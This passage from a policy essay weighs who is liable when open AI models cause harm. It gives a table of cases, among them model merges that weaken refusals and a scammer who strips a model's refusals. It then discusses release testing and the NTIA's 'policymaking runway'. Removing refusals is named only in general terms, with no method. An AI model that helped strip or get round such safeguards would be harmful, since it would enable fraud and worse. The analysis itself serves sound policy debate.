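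| F learned wrong doses from bad data | The firm, since A could not foresee it | The hobbyist or the firm | The firm | The firm, and the hobbyist if reckless |
| Merging weakens M's refusals and nobody notices | A, if it knew merges often do this and gave no warning | M's maker | M's maker, with the hub publishing a test score | M's maker for skipping the check, the firm towards its customers |
| Somebody strips I's refusals and runs scams with it | That person, and A if it released I without testing for this | That person | That person, and the hub if it ignored reports | That person, then A or the hub if either failed in its own duty |

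Few people dispute that the scammer is responsible, or that a firm selling medical advice should have duties. Even Howard, who opposes regulating AI development, names healthcare as an area where AI use should be regulated.

The main dispute is over the last row, where the scammer has vanished and the victims look for somebody who can pay. A supporter of upstream responsibility would make A pay if it had published a model whose safeguards it knew people could remove cheaply. Read strictly, that rule would make every open release a breach, because nobody has yet built safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning. Howard and the other critics are right to fear that version. A narrower rule would ask whether model I, without its refusals, gives a scammer much that other available models don't. If A tested for that before release and found that it didn't, A has met its responsibility, and the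 victims' loss falls on the public or on insurance, as it does with most fraud.

That question is much harder for a model that could help someone make a weapon. The harm could be too large for any compensation, and the modifier too obscure to deter, so safety has to depend more on the decision to release the model. The NTIA would watch the most capable closed models for early warning, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. It calls this delay the "policymaking runway". It warns that once an open model has a dangerous ability, it may be impossible to remove that ability from models built on it.
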